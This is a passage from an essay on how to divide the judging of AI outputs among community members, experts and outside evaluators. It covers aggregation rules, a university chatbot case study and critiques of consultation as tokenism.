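Form and accuracy are harder to separate than this arrangement suggests. If readers want summaries to explain why a study matters, a model may turn a statistical link between a pollutant and high blood pressure into a claim that one causes the other. Scientists therefore need to check the summaries again after readers change the prompt. Ideally, these scientists would not have written the papers, because authors have some reason to like a summary that makes their findings sound important.

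### Combining a 9, a 4 and an 8

Suppose a health service asks three panels to rate a leaflet about children's fevers, written in a regional dialect. Members give it 9 out of 10, domain experts 4 and external evaluators 8. The service will publish the leaflet if it scores at least 6, and has three rules to choose from:

- Under an average, the score is (9 + 4 + 8) / 3 = 7, so the leaflet passes.
- If every panel must give at least 6, the experts' 4 blocks it.
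- If each panel decides only its own criterion, members judge whether the leaflet is clear and respectful, experts whether the medical advice is right, and evaluators whether it treats other people fairly. The overall scores are then not enough, and the service has to ask each panel about its own criterion.

The best decision depends on why the experts gave the leaflet a 4. They may have found a wrong dose, or they may have found the doses correct but the dialect unprofessional. Suppose that members are happy with the language and evaluators have no objection:

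| Reason for the experts' 4 | Average | Minimum from every panel | Each panel decides its own criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dose is wrong | Publish | Reject | Reject until someone corrects the dose |
| The dialect seems unprofessional | Publish | Reject | Publish |

Averaging the scores means approving the leaflet with the wrong dose, and taking the minimum gives the experts a veto over the dialect. No other formula based on the three overall scores can distinguish the two cases, because the scores are 9, 4 and 8 in both. Giving the experts more weight doesn't help either. They would need more than 56 per cent of the total to pull the average below 6, and the leaflet would then be rejected for its dialect as well as for a wrong dose.

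Requiring a minimum from every panel is sensible when a mistake could seriously hurt someone, but the rule becomes stricter with each panel the service adds. If each panel wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good leaflets, and their mistakes are independent, three panels together block 27 per cent and six block 47 per cent. Mansbridge warns that group vetoes favour the status quo, which here may be a leaflet that parents struggle to read.

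Letting each panel decide only its own criterion has drawbacks too. It can lose useful observations, since a member who is a nurse may spot a wrong dose and a paediatrician may notice an insult. The service can avoid this by letting anyone raise a concern and leaving the decision to the responsible panel. A leaflet can also satisfy every panel and still fail as a whole, for instance if each panel asks for another caveat until the leaflet is too long to read. Somebody should therefore try the finished leaflet on parents who were not on any panel.

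### How one team's experts stopped scoring

A planned division of the judgement may not last. During the twelve weeks that Szymanski and colleagues spent with a university's chatbot team, most of the experts' share of the judging passed to the developers. The developers drafted the criteria from online guides to good teaching, and experts revised them in three 90-minute workshops. Some experts had trouble remembering that they were judging the criteria and not the chatbot. They also couldn't immediately see how a change in wording would affect the scores that a language model gave, so most of their edits were small.

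The team then asked experts to score the chatbot's answers. For each conversation, the experts had to read the whole exchange, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it. This was too tedious, so the developers took over, believing they had learned from the workshops how the experts would judge. A language model also scored answers, although its scores could change when the developers altered its instructions.

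The developers also came to decide which criteria mattered. If nearly every answer got a perfect score on a criterion, they suspected it was unimportant and tried another that would distinguish their chatbot from a rival model. That makes sense for comparing two models but is risky for safety. Nearly every answer should pass a test for dangerous advice, and the team needs to keep the test to notice when an answer fails.

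Each of these changes saved time without requiring a decision to give experts less say. The experts were also unusually willing to take part. They were paid, and they trusted the university that ran the project. Members of a community who work unpaid for a company they don't know may drop out sooner.

A small but regular task might keep experts involved for longer. Suppose the developers' verdicts differ from the experts' on 5 per cent of conversations. If experts rescored 50 random conversations a month, they would have about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of finding at least one difference each month.

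### Consultation without power

Critics of participation have long complained that organizations ask people for their views and then do as they please. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on urban planning, described an eight-rung ladder of citizen participation, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She put consultation on the fourth rung and classed it as tokenism, because it does not guarantee that anyone will act on what citizens say. Johnson and colleagues cite the ladder and describe their own one-off workshops as "participation as consultation".

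The charge applies fairly widely:

| | Who sets the criteria | Who scores | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | The company | Two raters and sometimes an arbitrator | The company |
| Community rubrics | Members, with researchers choosing among their points | A researcher and GPT-4o | The researchers |
| Staged workflow | Experts, lay users and models | People or models | Not settled |
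| Louisville summaries | Residents for form, researchers for accuracy | Nobody; groups discuss the summaries | The researchers |
| University chatbot | Developers and experts | Mostly developers and a model | The developers |

Consultation can still change the result, as it did with the braille keyboard. It also takes less time, and many people may prefer a paid hour to a year on a committee. But some payments were modest. Johnson and colleagues paid British participants £75 and Indian participants 500 rupees, or about £5, and the people in Louisville received food and drink.

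A good test for token participation is whether members can change a decision the company would prefer to keep. A company could require members' approval for the final rubric, or let them delay a release until the company answers their objections in writing.

In *“A Contingent ‘Yes’” Revisited*, Mansbridge (2023) still thinks her four conditions are relevant in most cases, but accepts that she had said too little about situations where only power can counteract power. She also makes an exception for Indigenous peoples with a treaty right to representation, who do not have to show that their presence would improve decisions. Similarly, a community that owned the recordings used to train a speech model could make its approval of the model's output a condition of the contract.

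Companies usually stop at consultation because of scale. Johnson and colleagues say their method is not feasible for the thousands of communities that a general-purpose model affects. The researchers' time would cost far more than paying participants. Ten people at £75 each produced rubrics for two objects, or £375 per object. At that rate, 50 objects for each of 1,000 communities would cost about £19 million, which the largest AI companies could afford. Johnson and colleagues suggest first showing members a rubric written by a model, and holding full workshops only if the rubric is badly wrong. That would probably have made the saree workshop unnecessary and shown that the notetaker needed one.

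### Who assigns the questions

In English and American jury trials, the jury decides questions of fact and the judge decides questions of law. The judge also decides whether a question is one of fact or law, and so controls what the jury gets to consider. Whoever divides the questions about an AI output between members and outsiders has similar power.

The tip about disclosing autism at work goes to the coaches if it raises a question about job losses, and to autistic workers if it raises a question about how to live. Without overruling anyone, a company that wanted to remove the tip could call it a safety issue and send it to the coaches, while one that wanted to keep it could call it a matter of preference and send it to the workers.

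Dividing the question further helps, since coaches could estimate the risk and workers could say how much risk is worth taking. But both groups can reasonably claim the right to decide how strong the evidence of harm must be before the chatbot adds a warning.

Before rating begins, a company could publish which questions each panel will judge, let any panel challenge the assignments and ask a mixed panel to settle the challenges. Somebody would still have to choose the mixed panel, so this doesn't remove the power to assign questions. But members could object before they knew the verdict, when the company would have less reason to dismiss their objection as disappointment with the result.

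Dividing the judgement may leave some questions that nobody is asked. Johnson and colleagues held workshops where they asked people from Kerala how a snake boat should look in an AI-generated picture, but not whether they wanted companies to generate such pictures. Panels could raise such questions if the company ended each session by asking what else it should have asked, and published the answers.
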